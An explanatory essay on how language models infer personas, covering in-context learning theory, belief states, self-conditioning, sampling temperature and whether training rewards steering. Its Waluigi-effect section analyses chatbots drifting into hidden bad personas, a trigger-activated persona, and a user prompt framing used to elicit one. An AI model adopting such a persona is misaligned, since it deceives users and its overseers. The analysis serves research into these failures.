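Under Xie and colleagues' condition, the evidence each example provides against a rival concept must exceed a bound on the misleading effect of the jump between examples. This evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the rival's predictions and those of the right concept, added up over the tokens in one example. When the condition holds, the log odds move further against the rival with each example, on average. If it holds for every rival, the posterior probability of the right concept approaches 1, and Xie and colleagues prove that the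 predictor's top answer is then the best possible one in the limit of infinitely many examples. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet because they provide more evidence per jump. If a rival is too similar to the right concept to rule out, its predictions are also similar, and under further assumptions the remaining error shrinks as the examples get longer.

The theorem assumes that the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that the right concept occurs in training. It also covers only which answer is most probable, not the probability the model assigns to it. A model could satisfy the theorem by picking the right persona while assigning it far too high a probability.

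To see whether trained networks behave this way, Xie and colleagues made a synthetic dataset, GINC, with five concepts and 1,000 documents totalling about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network, and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. For both types, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. Extra examples didn't help a transformer when the training data contained only one concept or when the transitions between tokens were random. The transformer also failed on prompts from five concepts missing from its training data.

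Some results fit poorly with the argument from log loss. On the version of GINC with 50 distinct tokens, the largest transformer and the LSTM had nearly the same loss on new documents, 1.33 and 1.35, but on the longest prompts the transformer got 85 per cent right and the LSTM 96 per cent. Two networks can evidently predict documents about equally well and still differ on unusual prompts. Reordering the same four examples also changed a transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points, although the examples were independent and their order carried no information. On another version of the dataset, the network did worse with a few examples than with none, perhaps because the format was unfamiliar.

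The failure on new concepts matters here because users can invent characters that no document contains, such as a Viking accountant who apologises for everything. A model that could only choose among whole authors from its training data would have no suitable one. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model might handle some new concepts by combining parts it has learned separately, in this case the Viking, the accountant and the apologies. Mao and colleagues describe experiments by Raventós and colleagues in which networks trained on a few linear functions chose among those functions, while networks trained on many could fit new ones. Pretraining text has so many authors that real models may well resemble the networks trained on many functions, but Mao and colleagues note that the existing studies of how models select a known source used synthetic data or pure theory.

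### Belief states inside the network

If a network estimates what source is producing its text, that estimate may be visible in its internal activity. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for such estimates in small transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models. They call each estimate a "belief state", meaning the probabilities of the hidden states given the tokens so far. With three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, where a corner means certainty about one state and the centre means all three are equally likely. Each new token moves the point according to Bayes' rule.

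For one of the processes, the points that a perfect predictor can reach form a fractal. Shai and colleagues recorded the trained network's activity, which had 64 dimensions at each layer, and found the same fractal in a flat two-dimensional slice of it. The pattern became clearer during training. When they repeated the analysis with the belief states randomly reassigned to different contexts, the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the method had not imposed the pattern.

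Another process had 36 belief states, many of which implied the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. The network represented these states differently. Distances between points in its activity closely matched the distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but not the distances between next-token predictions (0.31). Tracking such differences can lower the loss on later tokens. For example, a polite author and a rude one may both open with "Dear Sir", but their writing will differ by the second sentence. A recurrent network has to keep this distinction in its summary of the text so far. A transformer can look back at the whole context at every step, so it was less obvious that it would keep the distinction too.

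Shai and colleagues suggest that a real language model has to infer both which user it is reading and that user's current state. Their networks were much simpler, each learning a single process with three to five hidden states and two or three tokens. The study did not test whether the networks carried out Bayesian updates. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) later explained how attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in a transformer, could build the belief states.

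In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for belief states in six open language models trained on ordinary data. They gave the language models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models therefore had to infer the process as well as its current state. Their predictions improved rapidly over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, a linear formula could recover the belief states from the language models' activity, with peak R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. When Balcells and colleagues replaced one belief state with another inside the network, the predictions generally shifted to match the new state. So large models can handle at least some unfamiliar sources, unlike the small transformer that failed on new GINC concepts.

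The high R² values are somewhat weaker evidence than they appear. For most of the processes, Balcells and colleagues could recover belief states surprisingly well even from activity on patternless letter sequences, as long as they calculated the belief states from the last few letters. A network that merely recorded recent letters would therefore score well too. The true sequences usually scored higher, by about as much as the theory predicted. It is also unclear whether the extra information in the belief states affects predictions beyond the next token.

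### Copying and other shortcuts

A network can predict text correctly without working out its source. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on two kinds of synthetic text, one about Mr Dursley and the other about Mr Wonka. After seeing one name, a perfect predictor can be certain which kind it is reading. But a network can make the same predictions with an induction head, a mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "Dursley" followed the previous "Mr", the induction head predicts "Dursley" again, without needing to represent the book or its author.

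Dai, Gao and colleagues (*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, 2026) compared 12 open language models with several known methods for predicting hidden Markov models. As the context grew, the models' predictions approached those of a perfect predictor, but no single method matched them in every case. The researchers ruled out a standard method that explicitly estimates the process's parameters. When they altered one model's internal activity, the best match was a simpler method that predicts from the last few tokens and learns from the sequence how much weight to give each. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, they could read the belief state accurately, but replacing the activity that contained it did not change the predictions as expected. They conclude that language models use short-range approximations, even when taking account of earlier text would lower the loss.

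Balcells and colleagues are more favourable to the Bayesian account, but they measured similar accuracy. The models typically predicted about as well as someone who knew the process but could see only the last three to five letters, even though their internal activity usually contained enough information for better predictions. The two studies are compatible because a model's activity can contain a good estimate of the hidden state while the model uses only part of it.

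The argument from log loss concerns only a model's probabilities, not how the network computes them. For personas, though, the method matters whenever a shortcut such as copying would lead to different text than an estimate of the author would. If a letter opens with three rude sentences about parking, a model could easily produce a fourth by copying. It would need something closer to an estimate of who is writing to be rude about the choir's Christmas concert in entirely new words.

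## What happens when a model treats its own words as evidence

The mixture formula describes predicting text that somebody has already written. When a program uses a model to generate text, that text doesn't exist yet, but the model still treats each token drawn so far as evidence about the author. The revised estimate of the author then shapes the next draw. In a perfect Bayesian predictor, this loop does not push the persona steadily in one direction.

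### Two personas

Suppose a model is writing a character's answers to a questionnaire, and two personas are equally likely. The agreeable one says "yes" to any question with probability 0.8, and the contrary one with probability 0.2. Before the first answer, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. If the program draws "yes", Bayes' rule raises the probability of the agreeable persona to 0.8. If it draws "no", the probability falls to 0.2. Each answer comes up half the time, so the average probability of the agreeable persona is still 0.5.

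The first answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", but after a "yes", the model gives another "yes" a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Two yeses therefore occur in 34 per cent of runs and raise the probability of the agreeable persona to 0.94, while two noes occur equally often and lower it to 0.06. The other 32 per cent of runs have one of each and return it to 0.5, so the average over all runs is still 0.5.

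Each "yes" adds 2 bits to the log odds of the agreeable persona, and each "no" subtracts 2. Once the model's probability for the agreeable persona is close to 1, about four answers in five are "yes", so the log odds grow by 1.2 bits per answer on average. In almost every run, the probability of one persona ends up close to 1, and the runs split evenly between the two personas. This even split across many runs from the same starting point shows that the model had no preference, though someone who saw only one run could easily conclude that it was determined to keep the character agreeable.

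*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, an essay on training models to imitate people, points out that sampling from a mixture is equivalent to drawing the hidden cause first and then writing as if one had observed it. If the program had tossed a coin to choose a persona and then used only that persona's probabilities, the completed questionnaires would have had exactly the same statistics. As in twenty questions, this equivalence doesn't mean the model chose a persona in advance.

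### The martingale property

The average stays the same for any number of personas and any evidence, as long as the program samples from the model's own probabilities. If x stands for the next token and a for a persona, then in any given context

average next belief in a = Σ p(x) × p(a | x) = Σ p(a) × p(x | a) = p(a)

Both products inside the sums equal the probability that persona a is the author and x comes next, factored in two ways. The last step holds because each persona's token probabilities add up to 1.

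Mathematicians call a quantity that behaves like this a martingale. The classic example is a gambler's money in a fair game. The gambler may end up rich or broke, but the expected amount after the next bet always equals the amount they have now.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, define the martingale property in terms of a model's predictions, which experimenters can measure without knowing what personas the model distinguishes. After n answers, the next answer and any later one must have the same probability of being "yes":

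p(answer n+1 is "yes" | first n answers) = p(answer n+k is "yes" | first n answers)

for every k, where the right-hand side is an average over whatever the model might generate in between. If the model writes nine answers to the questionnaire and reads them back, the probability of "yes" for the tenth may be high in one run and low in another, but over many runs it must average 0.5.

Falck and colleagues illustrate the property with a drug company that, halfway through a 100-patient trial, asks a language model to make up the other 50 results. The made-up patients contain no new information about the drug, so they shouldn't change the forecast on average. If they do, the model has created knowledge from nothing, which Falck and colleagues call an "introspective hallucination". They found violations of the property in models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4.

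This version of the property applies only when the order of the answers carries no information. It doesn't apply to letters, because "Dear Sir" is common at the top and rare on the second page. The version about beliefs applies even when the order carries information, as long as the author stays the same throughout.

When the property holds, a theorem by the mathematician Joseph Doob guarantees that the predictions in each run converge. In the questionnaire, the probability of "yes" converges to 0.8 in half the runs and to 0.2 in the other half.

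A model can also satisfy the property and still be wrong about people. If it had never learned that some letter-writers change their tone, its beliefs about the polite and rude authors would still average out perfectly, but its rude letters would stay rude more reliably than the newspaper's real ones. Testing for the property checks whether a model's predictions are consistent with each other, so it can miss a drive built into those predictions.

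### What the sampler adds

A program that lowers the temperature no longer draws from the model's own probabilities, so the average can move. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Σ p(y)^(1/T)

where y runs over all the tokens. As *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) notes, a temperature of 1 leaves the learned probabilities as they are. A temperature of 0.5 squares every probability before rescaling.

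Suppose the agreeable persona starts at 0.6 instead of 0.5. The model then gives "yes" a probability of 0.56. A "yes" would raise the agreeable persona to 0.86 and a "no" would lower it to 0.27. At temperature 1, the average is 0.56 × 0.86 + 0.44 × 0.27 = 0.60, the same as at the start. At temperature 0.5, the program draws "yes" 62 per cent of the time instead of 56, and the agreeable persona's average probability rises to about 0.63, although the network's weights and its probabilities are the same as before. With greedy decoding, the program picks "yes" every time, and the contrary persona never appears, despite its 40 per cent share at the start.

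When the two personas start out equally likely, a low temperature favours neither on average, but it makes each run settle on one sooner. After one "yes", the agreeable persona has a probability of 0.8, and at temperature 0.5 that probability rises to an average of 0.86 after the next answer. The low temperature also exaggerates the persona. Once nearly all the probability is on the agreeable persona, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8, but sampling at temperature 0.5 raises this to 0.94, a higher rate of agreement than anyone in the imagined training data has.

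Temperature acts on tokens, though, and the most likely token may belong to the less likely persona. Suppose a character is a shopkeeper with probability 0.6 or a pirate with probability 0.4. The shopkeeper opens with any of six greetings equally often, so each has a probability of 0.1, while the pirate always opens with "Ahoy". At temperature 0.5, the program draws "Ahoy" 73 per cent of the time instead of 40 per cent. So a low temperature can make a persona more likely merely because its speech is predictable.

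Programs have a good reason to use low temperatures, which improve the quality of generated text but reduce its diversity, according to earlier findings cited in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019). *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages* (2026) reports that earlier work on GPT-2 and Pythia, two openly available families of models, found that text was repetitive at low temperatures and incoherent at high ones. Excluding the least probable tokens may also prevent a rare line that would have revealed a different character. To look for a drive in generated text, an experimenter should therefore sample at temperature 1 without excluding any tokens.

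### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

A model can harmlessly learn who an invented character is from its own randomly sampled words. But it also uses its own words to infer facts about the world, which the sampling can't change.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an example in which one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which don't mention that the expert knew. In these records, the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to play, it picks a box at random, because the expert opened each one half the time. It then treats its own choice as if the expert had made it and predicts with certainty that it will win, although it will find the frog half the time.

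Ortega and colleagues call this a delusion. Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, a term from the theory of cause and effect for something set from outside the system. If θ stands for the hidden fact, a for the action and o for what the player then observes, ordinary conditioning gives

p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

while an intervention leaves out the middle term:

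p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The omitted term, p(a | θ), is the evidence an informed player's choice would have provided. A model that intervenes can still learn from the consequences of its choice, so after finding the frog it can infer where the prize is.

Checking the martingale property cannot detect this delusion. Half the runs become certain of the first box and half of the second, so the average belief stays at 0.5.

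Ortega and colleagues also simulated a gambler with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert who knows which is best picks it 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. They ran a model of this expert for twenty rounds at a time. In three runs the model treated its own choices as evidence, and two of those runs settled on a wrong machine. In another three it learned only from the payouts, and all of them mostly played the best machine by the end.

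Six runs are only an illustration, but the probabilities show why losing money didn't correct the mistake. An expert is six times as likely to pick machine 3 if machine 3 is the best as if machine 1 is. A loss on machine 3 is only three times as likely if machine 1 is the best as if machine 3 is. So whenever the model picks machine 3 and loses, it still doubles the odds that machine 3, rather than machine 1, is the best, because it treats its own pick as an expert's.

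### When this matters for personas

A model that treated all its own words as interventions would write terrible fiction. If a prompt mentioned only "an innkeeper", the model would not use the lines it had already written as evidence of his character. It would guess again at each new line, and he would switch at random between grumpy and jolly. Self-conditioning gives him a single character, and the model can't be wrong about him because he is invented.

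A model can treat its own guess as evidence when it plays a character who is supposed to know something the model doesn't. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that has to name the author of a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author in writing have usually looked it up, so the model then treats its guess as an informed statement and writes later sentences that support it, which can make a small error grow.

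The persona makes the mistake worse. A doctor who has examined a patient can write "the rash is fungal" without asking further questions. A model playing the doctor may write the same sentence without having seen the rash, and the more competent the doctor has sounded so far, the stronger the evidence his diagnosis seems to provide. *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* adds that the model will also ask as few questions as a doctor who already knows the answers. Staying in character then means being sure of a diagnosis that isn't based on an examination.

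A similar mistake can occur when the persona represents someone outside the text. Suppose a model drafts letters for a Mr Hall without having read any of his writing, and considers him equally likely to be polite or curt. It happens to sample a sentence that a curt man would be four times as likely to write as a polite one. The model's probability that Mr Hall is polite falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although he had no part in writing the sentence. If the prompt had included enough of his old letters to put that probability at 0.99, the same sentence would have lowered it only to 0.96. Ortega and colleagues also conclude that conditioning and intervening differ little when the rest of the context is informative about the hidden variable, but can differ greatly when it is ambiguous.

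Douglas and colleagues describe a related problem in which a model underestimates the character it is playing. In their example, a player lays three cards, each a diamond or a heart. Three diamonds always win, a game that opens with a heart wins half the time, and all other games lose. A model learns from players who choose at random and then has to produce a winning game. Two-thirds of the winning games in its training data open with a heart, so the model usually does too. If it opened with a diamond, it would play two more and win every time. But its first move reflects the random players in the data, most of whom lost after opening with a diamond.

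Both problems would remain in a perfect predictor, so more training on the same text doesn't help, but training the model on its own attempts can. Douglas and colleagues tested this with a game about opening a padlock with fifteen switches. The expert players knew the code, a third of which changed from game to game. After learning from the experts, a small transformer greatly overestimated the chance that its guesses would open the lock. When they then trained it on its own games, with the failures marked, the divergence between its predictions and the true outcomes fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while its success rate stayed at about 16 to 17 per cent.

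Reinforcement learning in post-training also trains the model on its own outputs, so it may teach an assistant that its guesses are less reliable than an informed author's statements, though Douglas and colleagues didn't test full-scale language models. If reinforcement learning does teach this, a base model should show more of this kind of false confidence than the assistant built from it.

### The Waluigi effect

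In March 2023, Cleo Nardo argued in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* that the loop in which a model treats its own words as evidence tends towards a particular persona, usually the wrong one. Nardo calls the well-behaved persona that developers want a "luigi", and its opposite, which may be pretending to be the luigi, a "waluigi". The names come from Nintendo's Luigi, Mario's brother, and his villainous double Waluigi.

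The essay's first claim is that training a model to have a desirable trait makes it easier to get the opposite trait out of it. Nardo gives several reasons, all based on what tends to occur together in text. A forum rule against discussing pink elephants suggests that somebody has been discussing them. If a man on the first page of a novel assures his questioner that he hates croissants, readers will suspect that he secretly loves them. And describing a character in detail takes a lot of information, but reversing that description takes very little more.

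The second claim is that a chatbot will tend to become its waluigi if the conversation goes on long enough. The waluigi is hiding, so it will say almost anything the luigi would say, and no polite line can rule it out. But the waluigi will eventually say something the luigi never would, such as that it loves croissants, and that one line rules out the luigi for good. Nardo concluded that the waluigis are "attractor states", which the model can fall into but not easily leave.

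As evidence, Nardo pointed to conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never became polite again. But users mostly shared conversations that had gone badly, so the examples don't show how often this happened. Ordinary self-conditioning would also tend to keep a chatbot rude once it had written several rude replies.

### Does the bad persona always win?

To test the argument with numbers, suppose the hidden bad persona has a prior probability of 0.1 and behaves well in 90 per cent of its replies, while the good persona always behaves well. The first reply then has a 1 per cent chance (0.1 × 0.1) of being bad. If every reply carried the same risk, 63 per cent of conversations would go wrong within 100 replies, and eventually all of them would.

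But the risk falls with each good reply, because the good persona is slightly more likely to produce one, which makes each good reply weak evidence against the bad persona.

| Replies so far | Runs that have revealed the bad persona | Belief in the bad persona if all replies were good | Chance that the next reply is then bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.100 | 1% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 0.037 | 0.37% |
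| 20 | 8.8% | 0.013 | 0.13% |
| 50 | 9.9% | 0.0006 | 0.006% |

At most 10 per cent of runs ever reveal the bad persona, however long the conversations last, and 10 per cent was its prior probability. Several commenters on the essay made this objection. One gave a similar example in which the bad persona had a prior probability of one half and half the runs revealed it.

Nardo was right that the change is one-way in this example. A single bad reply raises the belief in the bad persona to 1, where it stays. This is consistent with the martingale property, because a rare large jump in one direction can balance many small steps in the other. After ten replies, the belief is 1 in 6.5 per cent of runs and 0.037 in the rest, so the average is still 0.1.

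The change is reversible if good characters sometimes misbehave too. Suppose the good persona misbehaves in 1 per cent of its replies. A bad reply is then ten times as likely from the bad persona, and raises the probability of that persona from 0.1 to 0.53. About 24 good replies in a row bring it back to 0.1. Because recovery takes much longer than the original change, the change could easily look permanent in a few short conversations.

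The bound of 10 per cent depends on two assumptions. One is that a persona stays the same throughout, but a commenter questioned whether a model has any reason to expect a character to behave well for ever. If one good character in a thousand turned bad at each reply, and none turned back, 63 per cent would have turned bad after 1,000 replies. If the plots in its training text followed this pattern, a perfect predictor would reproduce it. Another commenter suggested that in those plots a good character is more likely to turn out to be a villain than a villain is to turn out to be good.

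The other assumption is that everything in the conversation comes from the model's own probabilities. But users write part of the conversation, and a user who wants the bad persona can keep supplying evidence for it. To bring out that persona, Nardo recommends treating the chatbot the way fiction usually treats bad characters, for instance by telling it that the rebellion has come to set it free. So the first claim, that the opposite persona is easy to call up, could be true even though the second doesn't follow.

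### A model that forgets

Some commenters defended the second claim on different grounds. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and older text has no effect. If the window in the example holds 20 replies, the probability the model assigns to the bad persona can never fall below 0.013, because earlier good replies no longer count. Once it reaches that level, each further reply has a 0.13 per cent chance of being bad. The first bad reply comes after about 750 more replies on average, and practically every run eventually produces one.

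This does depart from the martingale property, because the model loses evidence. But the bad reply can also drop out of the context window. A persona that still behaves well 90 per cent of the time has a 12 per cent chance of getting through any given 20 replies without a lapse, and after that nothing in the window would count against the good persona. For the change to last, the bad persona must stop pretending to be good after its first bad reply. One commenter assumed this, and the argument works under that assumption.

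How much this matters depends on the length of the context window. Current models can often read hundreds of thousands of tokens. With 1,000 good replies in the window, the odds against the bad persona in the example would be more than 10^46 to 1. A persona that misbehaves only once in 1,000 replies would be harder to rule out. Its probability would still be about 0.04 after 1,000 good replies, although the chance that it would cause misbehavior in the next reply would be only about 1 in 25,000.

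In the comments, Nardo accepted that the objection might be right about the mathematics and that "attractor" might be the wrong word. In response to the point about context windows, Nardo agreed that forgetting favours the waluigis, but conceded that the transitions "aren't inevitable", because a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word endlessly. The example supports Nardo's remaining claim about speed, that the probability of the good persona can grow only slowly, while that of the bad one can jump to almost 1 in a single token.

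Nardo also suggested that training has already removed the waluigis that misbehave at random, leaving only those that behave perfectly until a particular phrase triggers them. Good replies would not be evidence against such a persona, so its probability would never fall, but it wouldn't rise either. A commenter made the same point about the essay's claim that reinforcement learning may strengthen hidden waluigis. If they behave exactly like the luigi during training, they get the same reward, so training wouldn't strengthen them relative to it.

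Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, derive a Waluigi effect from a different mechanism. They treat a model as a combination of personas. Each persona's probabilities are raised to a power, which serves as its weight, and the results are multiplied together, whereas a mixture would average the probabilities. If developers increase the weight of the good persona but keep the model's overall behaviour almost unchanged, as they often try to do in post-training, the increase must be cancelled out by other personas that agree with the good one losing weight or by at least one that opposes it gaining weight.

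The theorem is sound, but its result follows largely from the requirement that behaviour hardly change. For the same reason, it doesn't predict that a chatbot will turn bad as a conversation goes on. Lee and colleagues add that "persona" and "Waluigi" are only convenient names for parts of their mathematical model, which need not correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained network.

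## Whether training rewards keeping a persona

Pretraining doesn't reward a model for steering text towards steady characters. Text with steady characters is easier to predict, but developers score the model on text it didn't write, so it can't lower its prediction loss by steering. Reinforcement learning can reward such steering, because it scores the model's own replies.

### The pretraining loss

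For a document with tokens x₁ to x_T, the total loss is

L(w) = −Σ log p_w(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

where w stands for the network's weights. All the tokens come from a document that already exists. If the model gives "grumbled" a probability of 0.9 and the document has "laughed", the model pays for its mistake, and the next context contains "laughed". No term in the sum depends on what the model would have written.

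Suppose that, at a certain point in a kind of story, the innkeeper stays grumpy 30 per cent of the time and changes 70 per cent of the time. The rest of the story costs the model 20 bits if he stays grumpy and 50 bits if he changes. If the model gives staying grumpy a probability p, its expected loss is

−0.3 log p − 0.7 log(1 − p) + 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 50

The last two terms total 41 bits for any p. The first two are smallest at p = 0.3, where they total 0.88 bits. Raising p to 0.9 increases that to about 2.4 bits without reducing the later loss. If the model were scored on stories it had written itself, the later loss would be 20p + 50(1 − p), and always keeping him grumpy would reduce it by 21 bits.

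*How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a forum essay, calls this property of pretraining "consequence-blindness". A consequence-blind model can still look ahead. To predict the next move in a chess game, it may have to work out how the opponent will reply several moves later, and to choose well between "a" and "an", it needs some idea of the noun. In both cases it looks ahead only to predict the next token, and training doesn't reward it for where the text goes.

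"Simulators" noted that the characters can still have goals. An innkeeper may stay rude to keep travellers away, but the loss rewards the model for reproducing this behaviour only as often as such innkeepers appear in the training data.

### Preparing for later tokens

Although pretraining doesn't reward a model for changing later text, it does reward internal work that helps to predict it. Attention lets later positions use the network's activity at earlier ones, so when the loss at the fiftieth token is high, training also adjusts the computations at the tenth. If w_i stands for the weights as used at position i, and L_j for the loss on the prediction made at position j, the full training signal is

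Σ_i Σ_{j≥i} ∂L_j/∂w_i

The terms with j equal to i improve each position's own prediction, while those with j greater than i make that position's activity more useful to later positions.

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two ways a network's earlier activity can help later predictions. In "pre-caching", the network computes something that is useless for the current prediction because it will be useful later. With "breadcrumbs", whatever helps the current prediction also happens to help later ones. For example, a network is pre-caching if it works out at "Dear Sir" whether the writer is rude, when only later tokens depend on it. The estimate is a breadcrumb if the network makes it after an insult, to predict the next word, and it also helps predict the rest of the letter.

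To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues trained models without the terms where j is greater than i, a method they call myopic training. Later positions could still read earlier activity, but training no longer shaped that activity to improve later predictions.

The first experiment used a task that calls for pre-caching. A small network read a series of random numbers, with a switch set randomly at each position. It had to output the current number when the switch was off, and a sum of sines calculated from the previous ten numbers when it was on. The easiest method is to calculate each sine as soon as its number appears, then add up the stored results when needed. With the switch always on, the error was 0.0074 after ordinary training and 1.26 after myopic training, no better than always answering zero. The ordinary network learned to store the sines even when the switch was on only 1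 per cent of the time, and each stored sine had about a 90 per cent chance of never being used.

The difference was much smaller for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 network from scratch and got an average loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A network with no access to earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text came from breadcrumbs.

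The gap widened with size in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion weights. But these models had already undergone ordinary pretraining, so part of the gap may come from disrupting what they had learned. The training passages were also only 64 tokens long, too short to show whether a network prepares for a character's return several pages later. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports the same pattern in informal experiments, where myopic training reduced performance minimally at 117 million weights and more as size grew towards 1.5 billion, but it gives no figures.

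How far ahead models prepare seems to depend on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found that the information a network's activity carried about its future output mostly concerned the next few tokens when the text followed an artificial grammar, but extended further ahead when the network had to find a path through a graph.

A network can also compute something useless at one position without preparing for later ones. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) point out that a transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation learned because it helps in one place also runs in places where it doesn't, which they call circuit sharing. In a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, they found that pre-caching and circuit sharing had both helped to build representations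 of squares that had no effect on the legal next moves, while the immediate prediction had not clearly contributed. An estimate of the author at "Dear Sir" could come from either pre-caching or circuit sharing, so finding one would not prove that the network had prepared it for later.

### Accuracy now or accuracy later

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that a model "can and will implicitly sacrifice" accuracy on the next token for accuracy on later tokens. A commenter asked whether this would happen even with unlimited capacity. Two others replied that it wouldn't, because a model makes this sacrifice only when calculations for different tokens compete for limited capacity.

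The probability of two tokens in a row is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. A model with enough capacity can get both probabilities exactly right, so improving one never requires worsening the other. A real network has a fixed amount of computation at each position, so it may have to trade accuracy on one for accuracy on the other.

Another commenter used a toy model to show why this compromise isn't steering. One shared component processes the prompt, and two output components use the result to predict a first answer and then a second. During training, the second output component receives the true first answer, not the model's guess. The shared component is trained on both predictions, so training may reduce its accuracy on the first to improve the second. The first output component isn't trained to improve the second prediction, because its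 guess doesn't affect that prediction during training.

Suppose the prompt is the number 10, the first answer is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second answer is the eleventh. If the first output component encoded a hint for the second in the far decimal places of its answer, its loss would increase because the true answer is exactly 55, and the second component would never receive the hint.

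Two studies measured how much next-token accuracy models give up to anticipate later tokens. Wu and colleagues trained a second GPT-2 that could read the ordinary network's activity at earlier positions and had only the next token to predict. Its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's. *LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) studied the same tradeoff in models of about 1.5 billion weights explicitly trained to anticipate later tokens. It defines "anticipation cost" as the rise in next-token loss divided by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. This ratio varied greatly between methods, and the best version of the paper's own method gave up almost no next-token accuracy.

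The targets in this method are the model's own later internal states. Czinczoll and colleagues note that the model could therefore trivialise the task by making all its states alike. To prevent this, they stop the training signal from flowing through the targets, and in some versions they also penalise similarity between states. So training can reward a model for becoming predictable when the model influences its own targets, although here this applies to its internal activity and not to the text.

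Limited capacity could also distort personas, but it would not obviously make them steadier. A network that can keep only a crude estimate of the author might portray a moody diarist as too even-tempered, or a steady one inconsistently.

### When models write the training text

The pretraining argument assumes that the training text doesn't depend on the model. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* warns that this assumption partly fails when models write some of that text. The essay is an example, since GPT-4 wrote most of it under human direction, and later training sets scraped from the web may well include it.

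A commenter objected that a model trained on another model's text is not predicting itself. That seems right for a single training run. The text is fixed before the run begins, so the loss has no term for what the new model would write.

Over several generations of models, though, personas could become steadier even if training didn't reward steadiness. In the earlier questionnaire example, the agreeable persona said "yes" 80 per cent of the time, but sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raised this to 94 per cent. A new model trained on those answers would learn to say "yes" 94 per cent of the time, which is the correct rate for its training text. Personas could also become steadier if people mostly published the conversations in which a chatbot stayed in character and new models were trained on those.

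When a model recognises that it is continuing its own text, its prediction helps to determine the right answer, and training on human documents doesn't settle what it should predict. According to the essay, larger models often come to write as if they knew they were language models. A sceptical commenter asked for a reproducible example from a base model that nobody had steered in that direction. Others said they had seen the behaviour too, but nobody in the discussion supplied such an example.

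### Testing for steering

A trained network could still steer its text in contexts that the loss doesn't cover. One test is to find a token that rarely comes next but leads to very predictable text. For example, if a multiplication table follows a certain heading one time in a thousand, a good predictor should start a table there about that often. A network that starts one much more often might be steering toward text that is easier to predict.

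*Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023) proposes a game in which a system repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against its past and future selves. Cooperating lowers its reward now and raises it at the next step, so a system that ignores consequences should never cooperate. If the prompt explains the goal to a language model, the result may depend on the wording. The preferred method is therefore to fine-tune the model in the game with rewards for the current step only, and to treat any cooperation after that as a warning sign.

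A commenter pointed out that a model might cooperate because it is imitating a person who plans ahead. The proposal's author suggested moving far enough from the training text to rule out simple imitation, perhaps by using an invented language. The commenter suggested looking for behaviour that recurs across a surprisingly wide range of prompts. This test would also work for personas, since a drive to keep one should show up in many kinds of story, while imitation should vary with the genre.

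The coin-toss experiment by Marks and colleagues is nearly a test of steering, because the word "heads" or "tails" decides which task follows. The preference for one result appeared mainly after post-training, so any steering probably didn't come from pretraining.

### Scoring the model's own replies

Post-training often begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on example conversations. This uses the same loss as pretraining on a smaller set of texts, so it is just as blind to consequences. Reinforcement learning has a different objective:

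- Pretraining minimises the average of −Σ log p_w(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}) over documents x from a fixed collection.
- Reinforcement learning maximises the average of R(c, y) over replies y that the model itself writes, with probability p_w(y | c), to prompts c.

R is the score for a whole reply. Changing the weights now changes which texts get scored, so an early token can be rewarded for what it leads to. After OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, a commenter on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* noted that the model's token choices now depend on their consequences, because the chosen tokens become input to its later reasoning.

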